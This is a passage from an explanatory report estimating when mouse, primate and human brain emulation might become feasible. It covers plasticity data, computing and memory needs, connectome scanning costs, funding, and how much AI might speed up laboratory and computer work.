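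The rules of synaptic plasticity are hard to measure because no current method can follow all of a brain's synapses over days. An electrode attached to a cell usually works for minutes or hours. An electron microscope can show every synapse in a piece of tissue, but only after the animal is dead. Researchers could compare the brains of trained and untrained mice, but wiring also differs between mice for reasons unrelated to training. Separating the effects of training from these other differences would take many connectomes, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too expensive even for small volumes of mouse brain. They also found no substantial data on plasticity in larval zebrafish, whose brains are much easier to record.

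Faster scanning would make these comparisons cheaper, but it would not show how an individual synapse changed over a week. A lack of data on this plasticity could therefore delay an emulation that learns, even after the connectome is mapped.

### How much computing would a mouse need?

For a brain with *N* neurons, the simplest estimates of computing speed *C* and memory *M* are

$$C = N \times c \qquad M = N \times m$$

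where *c* is the number of operations per neuron per second and *m* is the number of bytes per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. Multiplying these by 70 million neurons gives 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s, where one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. They round the speed to about 0.1 petaFLOP/s.

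Schons, who co-wrote their report, gives the same memory figure but 50 to 100 times as much computing power, at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. His essay also gives a lower figure for a mouse, 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s, based on 1 to 10 million operations a second for a simple neuron.

The most likely explanation is that the lower figures leave out the work of updating synapses. With *S* synapses per neuron, a fuller estimate is

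$$C = N \times (c_{\text{neuron}} + S \times c_{\text{synapse}})$$

Most programs update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second. If updating a synapse takes eight operations, each synapse needs 80,000 operations a second. A mouse brain with 1,000 to 2,000 synapses per neuron would need 5.6 to 11 petaFLOP/s for its synapses, which is close to Schons's estimate.

Under the same assumption, the human neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex, would need 13 exaFLOP/s (13,000 petaFLOP/s) for its roughly 164 trillion synapses. This is close to Schons's estimate of about 10 exaFLOP/s for the whole brain. The memory estimates probably agree because both include synapses. At 15 bytes per synapse, 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron is enough for 1,000 to 2,000 synapses.

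The lower estimate could still be realistic for a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire twice a second on average, such an event-driven program makes 5,000 times fewer synapse updates. Each update takes more computation because the program must calculate how the synapse has changed since the last spike. If each update took ten times as much computation, the synapses would require 0.02 petaFLOP/s instead of 10, and the neurons would account for most of the total. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire often, and few programs that run on GPUs support this method well.

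All these figures cover running a finished model. Fitting its parameters could take far more computing, because the program has to repeatedly run the model, compare it with recordings and adjust it. If fitting a mouse model required 10,000 runs of ten minutes each, it would take 69 days at real-time speed on one cluster. Zanichelli and colleagues give no estimate for this step because the amount of computing depends so much on the model, the data and the method.

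### Why moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Schons estimates that a mouse simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20 GPUs. Memory probably determines this number, since 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold 1.6 terabytes. But a model that fits into memory might still run slower than full speed.

Suppose the model takes up 1.5 terabytes and each GPU can read 3 terabytes a second. Twenty GPUs would need 25 milliseconds to read the whole model once. A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second would have to read it every 0.1 milliseconds to keep up with real time, so it would run 250 times too slowly. The processors would be idle for most of that time while data loads. At this speed, the fitting example above would take 48 years instead of 69 days, unless many clusters shared the work.

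The gap between computing speed and the speed of moving data has been widening. Every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has increased 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates would multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29. A forecast based only on computing speed will give too early a date.

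Connections between chips matter because a neuron on one GPU may send spikes to neurons on thousands of others. Adding GPUs provides more memory and computing power but also creates more routes for spikes to travel. Event-driven programs reduce memory traffic, but spikes still have to reach every GPU that holds a receiving neuron.

### What the largest simulations had to leave out

In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues published a human-scale brain simulation that ran on 14,000 GPUs. It had 47.8 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, all simple leaky integrate-and-fire cells. The wiring came from brain scans that divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average. The scans gave only the probability of a connection between two cubes, so the connections between individual neurons were guesses.

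*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) reports that Lu and colleagues arranged the GPUs in groups and sent messages between groups through a single bridge to reduce congestion. Even so, the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. At that speed, testing whether the model could remember something for a month would take ten years.

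Lu and colleagues adjusted the model to match scans of blood oxygen in a person's brain during a visual task. The simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75 across the cortex. This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the researchers had fitted it to the same kind of signal, and each point in a scan averages the activity of a huge number of neurons.

Lu and colleagues' model had fewer than 600 synapses per neuron. Wang and Aimone estimate that it included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine, which can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. They conclude that the largest supercomputers are roughly fast enough to model every synapse. However, estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the model could have included from 5 to 48 percent of them. Wang and Aimone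 also expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites could greatly increase the computing power needed.

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used much more detailed neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as biophysically detailed, with resolution below the level of a cell, and says that it simulated the cortex at rest. The simulation had about 62 neurons on each node, while Lu and colleagues fitted about 6 million on each GPU. The machines and running speeds differ too much for an exact comparison, but these numbers suggest that detailed neurons can need much more computing power than simpler ones.

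So far, larger computers have let researchers add more synapses sooner than more biological detail. The model that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine in September 2026 had twice as many synapses as Lu and colleagues' model, but its neurons were no more detailed.

Current supercomputers have enough computing power for a much more detailed mouse model. With 500 sections per neuron instead of five, the neurons would need about 28 petaFLOP/s and the synapses another 5 to 10, together about 2 percent of El Capitan's measured speed. A brain simulation would probably reach only a fraction of the machine's measured speed, and might run slowly. But computing is unlikely to delay the first mouse emulation by many years unless the model needs far more detail than this or takes an enormous number of runs to fit. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a shortage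 of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. More detailed neurons would make that shortage worse, because each added feature has parameters that researchers have to measure or infer.

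## Why are dates for monkeys and humans less certain than dates for mice?

A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging it with the same equipment would take roughly 2,400 times as much work. Several methods that could help with a mouse are also impractical or unethical in people. In the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, the typical respondent's range of dates spanned 50 years for a mouse emulation and at least 125 years for a human one.

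### How the work grows with the brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much data a complete scan would produce with voxels 10 nanometres wide. At two bytes per voxel, each cubic millimetre takes up 2 petabytes, so dividing their totals by 2 petabytes gives the brain volumes they assumed, in cubic millimetres.

| Brain | Volume (mm³) | Volume relative to mouse | Neurons relative to mouse | Images (exabytes) | Microscope-years | Proofreading (person-years) |
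|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 140 | 3,600 |
| Marmoset | 5,800 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 1,600 | 42,000 |
| Macaque | 104,000 | 208 | 90 | 208 | 29,000 | 740,000 |
| Human | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 333,000 | 8.6 million |

The microscope-years are for the fastest electron microscope in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, which should image about 0.3 cubic millimetres a month. The last column scales up the proofreading a mouse brain would need with Google's PATHFINDER software, assuming errors grow in proportion to volume.

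Sources differ somewhat on the volumes. *Functional Connectivity of the Brain Across Rodents and Humans* gives 415 cubic millimetres for a mouse brain, which would make a human brain 2,900 times as large. *Connectomes* gives the marmoset's brain mass as 10 percent of the macaque's, which suggests a marmoset volume nearly twice the one in the table.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters much more, and its effect grows with brain size. Suppose a laboratory can afford to map a mouse brain, and the cost per cubic millimetre then falls steadily. If costs halve every two years, mapping a marmoset brain will cost what the mouse brain did after about 7 years, a macaque brain after 15 and a human brain after 22. If costs halve every four years, the waits are 14, 31 and 45 years. The difference between these two rates therefore shifts the marmoset date by 7 years and the human date by more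 than 20.

### What changes besides size

Scaling up the mouse's figures gives only a rough estimate for larger brains, because their composition also differs. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species of mammal. A cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 49 times the mass in non-primates, because the neurons are larger and more widely spaced, but only about 12 times the mass in primates. A marmoset may therefore be a better guide to the human brain than its size suggests, while going from mouse to marmoset means switching from the non-primate pattern to the primate one.

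Nobody has a reliable rule for scaling synapse counts from mice to primates either. Wildenberg and colleagues found in 2020 that macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than corresponding mouse neurons. But the largest mapped samples of cortex contain about 4,400 synapses per neuron in the mouse and 9,400 in the human. That comparison is weak because the samples come from different areas and software counted most of the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers still know surprisingly little about how many synapses human neurons have in different areas, or how many of their connections are local.

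Longer axons are harder to trace, and a single uncorrected break in the trace cuts off every synapse beyond it. According to *Whole-brain Optical Imaging*, some axons span the whole brain, about 10 millimetres in a mouse and up to 167 millimetres in a human. At its error rate in mouse cortex, the tracing software PATHFINDER would make about eight mistakes on the shorter axon and 130 on the longer one. Tracing 90 percent of axons without a mistake would require cutting the error rate about 75-fold for the shorter length and 1,250-fold for the longer.

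Some of the connections that tracing errors could affect are very weak. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* reports that connections between areas of the marmoset's cortex vary in strength by five orders of magnitude, and that average strength is lower in larger brains. Tracing errors too few to noticeably affect a strong pathway could hide a weak one or create a false one that is equally weak.

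### Recording from monkeys and people

Microscopes can image only about 1.5 millimetres deep in living tissue, so they reach a smaller share of a larger brain. If brains were smooth balls, this outer layer would make up 66 percent of a mouse's brain, 35 percent of a marmoset's, 15 percent of a macaque's and 7 percent of a human's. In practice microscopes reach less, because they can't image the brain from every side.

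Calcium imaging usually requires adding a gene to the neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues rule out optical recording of single neurons in people for now. That leaves electrodes. Chung and colleagues inserted them into eight patients during brain surgery and recorded 596 neurons in total, about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. A hundred neurons is about one in every 860 million in the human brain. Electrode arrays left in the brain can work for years but often distinguish well under 150 neurons.

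Researchers can also keep slices of surgically removed brain tissue alive and measure how individual human neurons respond to current. These measurements could help them model particular cell types, but the slices have lost their connections to the rest of the brain. A human emulation would therefore depend almost entirely on inferring how neurons function from their structure, using rules learned in other animals. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* notes that primates have almost all the cell types found in mice, but that species differences can still prevent results in mice from applying to people. If the rules failed for some type of human neuron, modellers might have no recording that revealed the mistake.

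The lack of genetic tools also affects mapping, because the cheapest way to map a mouse brain may be unavailable for a human. E11 Bio's barcodes, one of the main hopes for reducing proofreading in mice, depend on viruses that deliver genes while the animal is alive. A human donor would have to accept such viruses throughout the brain before death, which raises an ethical problem. Delivery is also difficult, since one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Geneticists have bred genetically modified marmosets, so a marmoset that makes its own barcodes is at least conceivable.

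### Few animals and no second chance

Even a coarse map of a monkey brain can require many animals. In *A high-throughput neurohistological pipeline for brain-wide mesoscale connectivity mapping*, Lin, Takahashi and colleagues (2019) describe their work for Japan's Brain/MINDS project. They injected tracers, substances that travel along axons, to find out which regions of the marmoset brain connect to each other. Their full plan had 356 injection sites in one hemisphere. Each site needed two tracers in separate animals, and each animal could receive four injections, so the plan would have used about 178 marmosets. The method does not show individual synapses. Lin and colleagues considered a synapse-level map of a whole marmoset brain impractical, and pointed out that one map would not show how marmosets differ from each other.

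Mice are cheap enough that a team can start again with another one if, for example, it slices a brain and then finds that it should have labelled another receptor. Repeating the work with a monkey costs far more and needs a stronger ethical justification. A team emulating a particular person could not repeat the work, so it would want to have learned from earlier brains exactly what to measure.

### What researchers have mapped in primates

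Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue in 2024, using 1.05 cubic millimetres of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. Imaging took 326 days on one 61-beam electron microscope. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells. Correcting all 16,000 at that speed would take about 27 person-years.

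Monkey samples are much smaller than mouse samples. Loomba and colleagues imaged about 0.004 cubic millimetres of macaque cortex, or one part in 27 million of the brain. The 2025 survey of the field by Zanichelli and colleagues covers these samples but describes no project to map a whole monkey brain down to its synapses.

The most ambitious human project, SYNAPSE, uses X-rays at a much lower resolution. This collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays) aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. It has reached 1 cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in 2.3 years. At 20 nanometres, the brain would contain 3,375 times as many voxels, and imaging the same number per minute would take about 7,700 years. SYNAPSE plans to become at least ten times faster, but does not plan to image individual synapses. Collins proposed in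 2023 that swelling the tissue first could make up the difference in resolution, but the idea remains theoretical.

### What would a human scan cost?

Schons reached $100 billion for a first human connectome by multiplying his $100 million figure for a mouse by 1,000. Scaling by brain volume instead would have given $240 billion. Scaled by volume, the earlier mouse budget of $111 million to $360 million becomes $1.3 billion to $4.2 billion for a marmoset, $23 billion to $75 billion for a macaque and $270 billion to $860 billion for a human. Most of the human cost is proofreading, so the total would fall dramatically if software could do nearly all of that work.

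Estimates for the microscopes alone vary even more. The table below shows the equipment needed for a ten-year human scan, based on speeds and prices from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* and assuming that the machines run continuously and never need replacing.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a ten-year scan | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
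| Electron microscope, 61 beams | 1.05 million | 105,000 | $420 billion |
| Electron microscope, customized older model | 3.6 million | 360,000 | $90 billion |
| Electron microscope, fastest projected | 333,000 | 33,000 | $17 billion |
| Expansion, slowest light-sheet option | 545,000 | 55,000 | $6.5 billion |
| Expansion, fastest light-sheet option | 11,400 | 1,100 | $340 million |

The table's figure for the fastest electron microscope is close to an estimate cited by Zanichelli and colleagues of 30,000 machines for a ten-year scan. The expansion figures are much more speculative because they combine microscopes and tissue treatments that researchers have not yet used together. Researchers used the fastest option to image a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that processes smells, after swelling it to twice its length. The images were too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites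 and synapses. The estimate of $340 million assumes that swelling the tissue 4.5-fold would fix this. The method also dissolves each layer of gel after imaging it, so researchers could not stain the tissue again.

The 2026 essay that separates scanning from functionalization gives a similar figure, about $4 billion for enough expansion microscopes to scan a human brain in one year. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the essay's appendices, so the arithmetic is worth checking. The estimate starts with LICONN, which imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. A faster microscope called ExA-SPIM collects 56 times as many voxels a second, which reduces the total to 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

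The $4 billion calculation is correct, but it assumes a microscope that doesn't exist, one as fast as ExA-SPIM but with much smaller voxels. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because it images large areas in coarse detail. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* calculates that even after 24-fold expansion, its voxels would be 42 nanometres wide and 104 nanometres deep, which is probably too coarse to trace every neuron.

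The appendices also contain two errors of a factor of 1,000. The first is an imaging time of 6.5 hours per cubic millimetre, when LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Scanning a brain in a year with 16,000 microscopes would allow about 117 hours per cubic millimetre. The second error is in the estimate of laboratory space. A block 1 millimetre wide, expanded 16-fold, becomes 1.6 centimetres wide and fills about 4 millilitres, but the appendix gives 16 centimetres and 4 litres. It therefore puts the gel needed at any one time at about 26,000 litres instead of 27. Neither error affects the $4 billion figure, which is based on the number of voxels.

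The essay's $4 billion estimate covers only microscopes, and three or four full rounds of imaging for molecular labels would raise it to between $12 billion and $16 billion. The essay predicts that advanced AI will make tracing and proofreading almost free. Schons's $100 billion estimate is for a finished map, so it is compatible with the $4 billion figure.

### Waiting for the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a successful mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in a human one. A laboratory with enough money could scan a monkey or human brain first, but it would be guessing which molecules to label and how much detail to keep. Most primate forecasts therefore have the form

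$$T_{\text{primate}} = T_{\text{mouse}} + D$$

where *D* is the delay between the two. If the mouse could come any time between 2035 and 2060, and the delay could be anything from 10 to 35 years, the primate date could fall anywhere from 2045 to 2095. The extremes would be unlikely if the two uncertainties were independent, since a late mouse would often precede a short delay. But slow progress in proofreading or structure-to-function inference would delay the mouse and then lengthen the wait for the primate, which makes very late dates more likely.

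*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* suggests that expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible between about 2050 and 2075, and calls this highly uncertain. Even the earliest of those dates is later than Schons's date for a finished human emulation, which is the late 2040s. The estimate does not come from opponents of emulation, since one of the paper's authors works at E11 Bio and another at the Carboncopies Foundation.

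Forecasts for monkeys could narrow this disagreement, but only one of the main forecasts includes a monkey. Igarashi predicts a marmoset simulation in 2044, ten years after the mouse, which implies that the brain volume researchers can handle would double about every 2.8 years. At that pace, a macaque would follow in the mid-2050s and a human in the mid-2060s. Schons's dates, 2035 for the mouse and 2048 for the human, imply much faster growth. The volume would have to double every 1.2 years, and a marmoset would follow the mouse by only about four years.

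## Could more money or advanced AI bring the dates forward?

Schons's date for a mouse emulation depends on about $1 billion in funding that nobody has committed. Schons also assumes that AI will speed up only parts of the work. If either assumption is wrong, the date could move by a decade or more.

### A very small field

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think the worldwide total is probably below 5,000 even when it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

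They also estimate that basic neuroscience has received roughly $0.5 billion a year worldwide over the past 20 years, spread across many small academic grants. They cite no source for this, and a broader definition of basic neuroscience could give a figure several times higher. Only a small part goes to emulation, perhaps "low tens of millions" of dollars a year, according to a guess in the 2026 essay that separates scanning from functionalization. At $30 million a year, the field would take about 33 years to spend the $1 billion in Schons's mouse budget.

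Small grants are a poor fit for this work. The zebrafish recording behind ZAPBench and the scan of the same fish's brain have cost more than $10 million since 2019. According to Schons, the work took hundreds of rounds of trial and error. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend funding such projects through start-ups and focused research organizations, which are nonprofits like E11 Bio that concentrate on one engineering problem.

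Zanichelli and colleagues list projects that larger sums could pay for. About $10 million could pay for mapping 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or for recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects to see how individuals differ. About $100 million could pay for a first mouse connectome or an attempt to emulate an insect, and $1 billion could pay for an attempt to emulate a mouse. For a human emulation, they imagine a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies spending more than $10 billion, "in about a decade or more". If that coalition formed in 2036, it would have about 12 years to meet Schons's date of the late 2040s.

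### Forecasting the funders

Suppose a mouse emulation would take ten years once somebody provided $1 billion. To turn that into a date, a forecaster has to guess when the money will arrive. If the chance of this is *p* each year, the median wait is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln (1-p)}$$

years. A forecaster who thinks *p* is 20 percent should expect to wait about 3 years, which gives a median date of around 2040. At 5 percent, the wait is 13 or 14 years and the date is around 2050. These two forecasters could agree completely about the technology.

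Donors made several large commitments to neighbouring fields in 2025 and 2026. Astera Institute's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for research on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. At about $60 million a year, that programme alone may spend more than the whole emulation field. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera's co-founder McCaleb promised more than $1 billion over a decade for AI based on ideas from the brain. BioCentury's *Allen Institute launches atlas-to-therapy push in neurodegeneration* (2026) reported a $400 million programme to develop treatments for neurodegenerative diseases. Half the money came from the Allen Institute and a quarter from the Bezos family.

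None of these programmes aims at emulation, although some of their data and methods could help. They show that donors can find hundreds of millions of dollars for brain research, so a 20 percent annual chance of a large emulation project isn't absurd. But so far these donors have preferred to fund treating disease, understanding the brain and building AI.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

| Step | What AI could speed up | What sets the minimum time |
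|---|---|---|
| Raising animals | Choosing which animals to breed | About 11 weeks from mating to an adult mouse, and about four years for a macaque |
| Recording activity | Running the microscope and separating cells | An hour of behaviour takes an hour to film |
| Preparing tissue | Spotting failed samples early | Several weeks for the chemical treatments |
| Imaging | Keeping the machines running | The number and speed of the microscopes |
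| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly everything | Computing time |
| Fitting the model | Nearly everything | Computing time |
| Testing the emulation | Choosing the most revealing tests | A test of month-long memory takes a month in the living animal |

If AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

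A 15-year mouse project might consist of nine years of computer work followed by six years of laboratory work. If AI made the computer work 10 times faster, the project would take 6.9 years. If AI made it 100 times faster, the project would still take 6.1 years. The same limit applies to office work. One commenter discussing Thomas Kwa's analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers pointed out that if half of the work isn't coding, faster coding can at most double the output.

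AI might reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs, but the formula leaves this out. If good advice had let the zebrafish team succeed after half as many attempts, the team could have saved years, even if each attempt took just as long.

AI could also make a first mouse connectome more likely to find a funder by lowering its cost. If new methods save as much as their developers claim, it would cost $111 million to $360 million, mostly for proofreading. If proofreading became free, the cost would fall to between $28 million and $110 million, which many more donors could afford. The map might then arrive years earlier because somebody paid for it sooner, even if imaging were no faster.

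### How soon after AGI?

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across all the steps, because chemistry and physics limit how quickly laboratories can process tissue, and people need years of hands-on training to learn the necessary skills. He also mentions the cost of equipment, the ethics of using human brain tissue, and the chance that new discoveries will add to what must be measured.

He is right about the chemistry, but it can't explain much of his timeline. The minimum times in the table are mostly weeks or months, while his date for a human brain is more than 20 years away. Most of those years must therefore go to finding money, building equipment, recovering from failed attempts and working out what to measure. A much more capable AI might shorten all of these.

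The 2026 essay estimates how much time would remain if AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly led to superintelligent AI. The remaining delays would come from laboratory work. To learn how synapses change, researchers would grow neurons in dishes, which takes one to three months before experiments can start. They would then scan and emulate at least one mouse, perhaps at two months per attempt, to check that they were collecting the right data. They would risk a human brain only after that, and its chemical preparation would take several weeks before imaging was complete.

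The essay puts the total at about six months if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but calls more than a year more realistic. Even that seems optimistic, because nobody has yet built any of the 16,000 microscopes needed for a one-year human scan, and the essay estimates that manufacturers now produce only a few hundred comparable ones a year. Some tests would also take a long time. To find out whether an emulated mouse still remembers a maze after six months, researchers would have to wait six months to test the living mouse.

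The essay forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10 (2031 to 2036, counting from 2026). If Schons's late 2040s is close to the earliest date for a human emulation without AGI, AGI will probably come first, and spending money on emulation now would do little to bring the human date forward. The essay estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save only about nine days afterwards, because AI would soon redo most of the work. That estimate is very rough, and it doesn't apply to a fly or mouse emulation that researchers could finish before AGI. It would also be too low if AGI took much longer than forecast and the earlier research had time to mature.

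### The earliest dates

Alex Wissner-Gross of Eon Systems gives a much earlier date for humans. According to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), he said in March 2026 that people would be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. He believes AGI arrived in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and that the leading AI companies are already using AI to improve AI. He also compared Eon's virtual fly to the first, very limited stages of self-driving cars.

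The interview summary gives no schedule for the steps between the fly and a human. Eon was starting to raise money at the time, so Wissner-Gross had a reason to sound optimistic. To meet the 2031 date, somebody would have to scan a human brain at about the time the most hopeful researchers expect the first mouse connectome.

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario from AI Futures Project, gives an even earlier date. In it, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. According to *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a post in an online discussion group, the scenario classes technologies as science fiction, emerging or existing, and uploading becomes emerging in April 2028 and existing in October 2028. In one ending, robots scan the brains of dead humans in mid-2030 and store copies "for future study or revival".

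The AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that the scenario's date for AGI is roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median was somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after the scenario's date, and uploading would then be later too. By the 2026 essay's estimates, an emulation in October 2028 would require AGI by about October 2027, followed almost immediately by a huge programme to build microscopes.

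### What has AI sped up so far?

The best recent evidence on AI-assisted research comes from AI companies. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to on clearly defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, so AI alone may have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

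The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That makes the scenario's early AGI date more plausible but doesn't test its assumptions about laboratories.

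OpenAI has found that its agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably be slower than such measures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

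Much of this should transfer to the computer work in emulation. Tracing software is itself a trained AI model, and fitting a brain model to recordings is similar to training a neural network. Proofreading has fairly clear right answers, and researchers have released hundreds of thousands of expert corrections that AI can learn from. If AI doubled the speed of the computer work in the 15-year mouse project, that work would take 4.5 years instead of nine, and the whole project would take 10.5 years.

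The laboratory work is harder to speed up because feedback arrives slowly. A programmer can test and change code within minutes, while a technician may wait weeks to discover that a stain didn't reach the middle of a brain. If each attempt takes two months, a laboratory can make 60 in a row in ten years. It could run several at once, but it would still have to wait for their results before using them to plan the next ones.

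AI agents are also not yet reliable at deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

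LabBench may understate the agents' ability because it treats the laboratory's actual decision as the correct answer. An agent could lose marks for proposing a different experiment that would have worked just as well. None of the tasks came from brain mapping. But the result supports Schons's view that laboratory experience matters, at least for the models available in September 2026.

Another difficulty, described in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, is that routine experiments produce failed runs, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on published figures may leave out. OpenAI built 100 tasks from raw experimental data to measure how well agents handle such results. Success on these tasks would be useful evidence that AI can help a laboratory avoid failed attempts, but it would not show that AI can do the physical work.

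### Why the forecast has two peaks

If AI transforms laboratory work and someone is willing to fund the project, a human emulation could arrive within a few years of AGI. If AI speeds up only the computer work, the date may stay in the second half of the century or later. AI could also make emulation feasible but leave hardly anyone with a reason to fund it.

The economic case for human emulation would be weak if AI could already do the same work. The 2026 essay estimates that one emulated person would need about 20,000 graphics processors, costing around $40,000 an hour in total. A senior human employee costs about $200 an hour. Even if the emulation thought five times faster than a person, its work would cost 40 times as much. Metaculus forecasters may have reasoned similarly when they gave uploading only a 1 percent chance of happening within five years of AGI.

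But emulations have uses besides cheap labour. Scientists and doctors could still want them for experiments and testing treatments, and some people may want to be uploaded. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* presents advanced AI as the reason to emulate human brains. A society made much richer by AI could also afford many projects that look too expensive today.

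When a forecast has two peaks, its median can fall in a period that nobody considers especially likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI makes human emulation possible between 2032 and 2045, a 30 percent chance that emulation becomes possible between 2060 and 2110, and a 30 percent chance that it never does, with every year within each period equally likely. The median is then about 2077, even though each year between 2032 and 2045 is about five times as likely as 2077.

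Suppose good news about AI in laboratories raises the chance of the early outcome from 40 to 55 percent. The median then moves 33 years earlier, from 2077 to about 2044, even though the forecaster's beliefs about brains haven't changed.

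## How do uncertain inputs turn into an uncertain date?

If a capability multiplies by a factor *g* every year, the wait in years before it meets a requirement is

$$t = \frac{\log(\text{required} \div \text{current})}{\log g}$$

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, misjudging the gap by a given factor adds or subtracts a fixed number of years, while misjudging the growth rate multiplies the whole wait.

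### Recording a whole mouse brain

Schons puts the best current recordings at one million neurons, each sampled about 20 times a second, or 20 million samples a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse at full speed would take 14 billion samples a second, 700 times as many.

The project that Schons led gives two different growth rates. In a short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues write that the ability to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown a hundredfold since 2008. The two rates give

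$$10 \times \frac{\log 700}{\log 5} \approx 41 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad 17 \times \frac{\log 700}{\log 100} \approx 24 \text{ years}$$

Counting from 2025, the dates are about 2066 and 2049. The starting point is also uncertain because a recording that samples each neuron only twice a second leaves a 7,000-fold gap.

| Growth rate | 700-fold gap | 7,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold per decade | 2066 | 2080 |
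| Hundredfold in 17 years | 2049 | 2058 |

Even rounding can shift the forecast by about a decade. Schons writes that data rates have increased 1,000-fold over 40 years, but the figures in the same passage rise from 1,000 samples a second to 20 million, a 20,000-fold increase. A 1,000-fold increase would put a complete mouse recording in 2063, while a 20,000-fold increase would put it in the early 2050s.

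These dates illustrate the method and are not forecasts for a mouse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call raising the number of recorded neurons from one million to 100 million a key challenge for the next decade, but warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number. Such a cap could prevent a complete recording, though nobody will need one if structure-to-function inference works. Using the formula means assuming that the trend will continue and that a complete recording is needed, so it gives a date even if either assumption is wrong.

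### How wrong do trend lines usually turn out?

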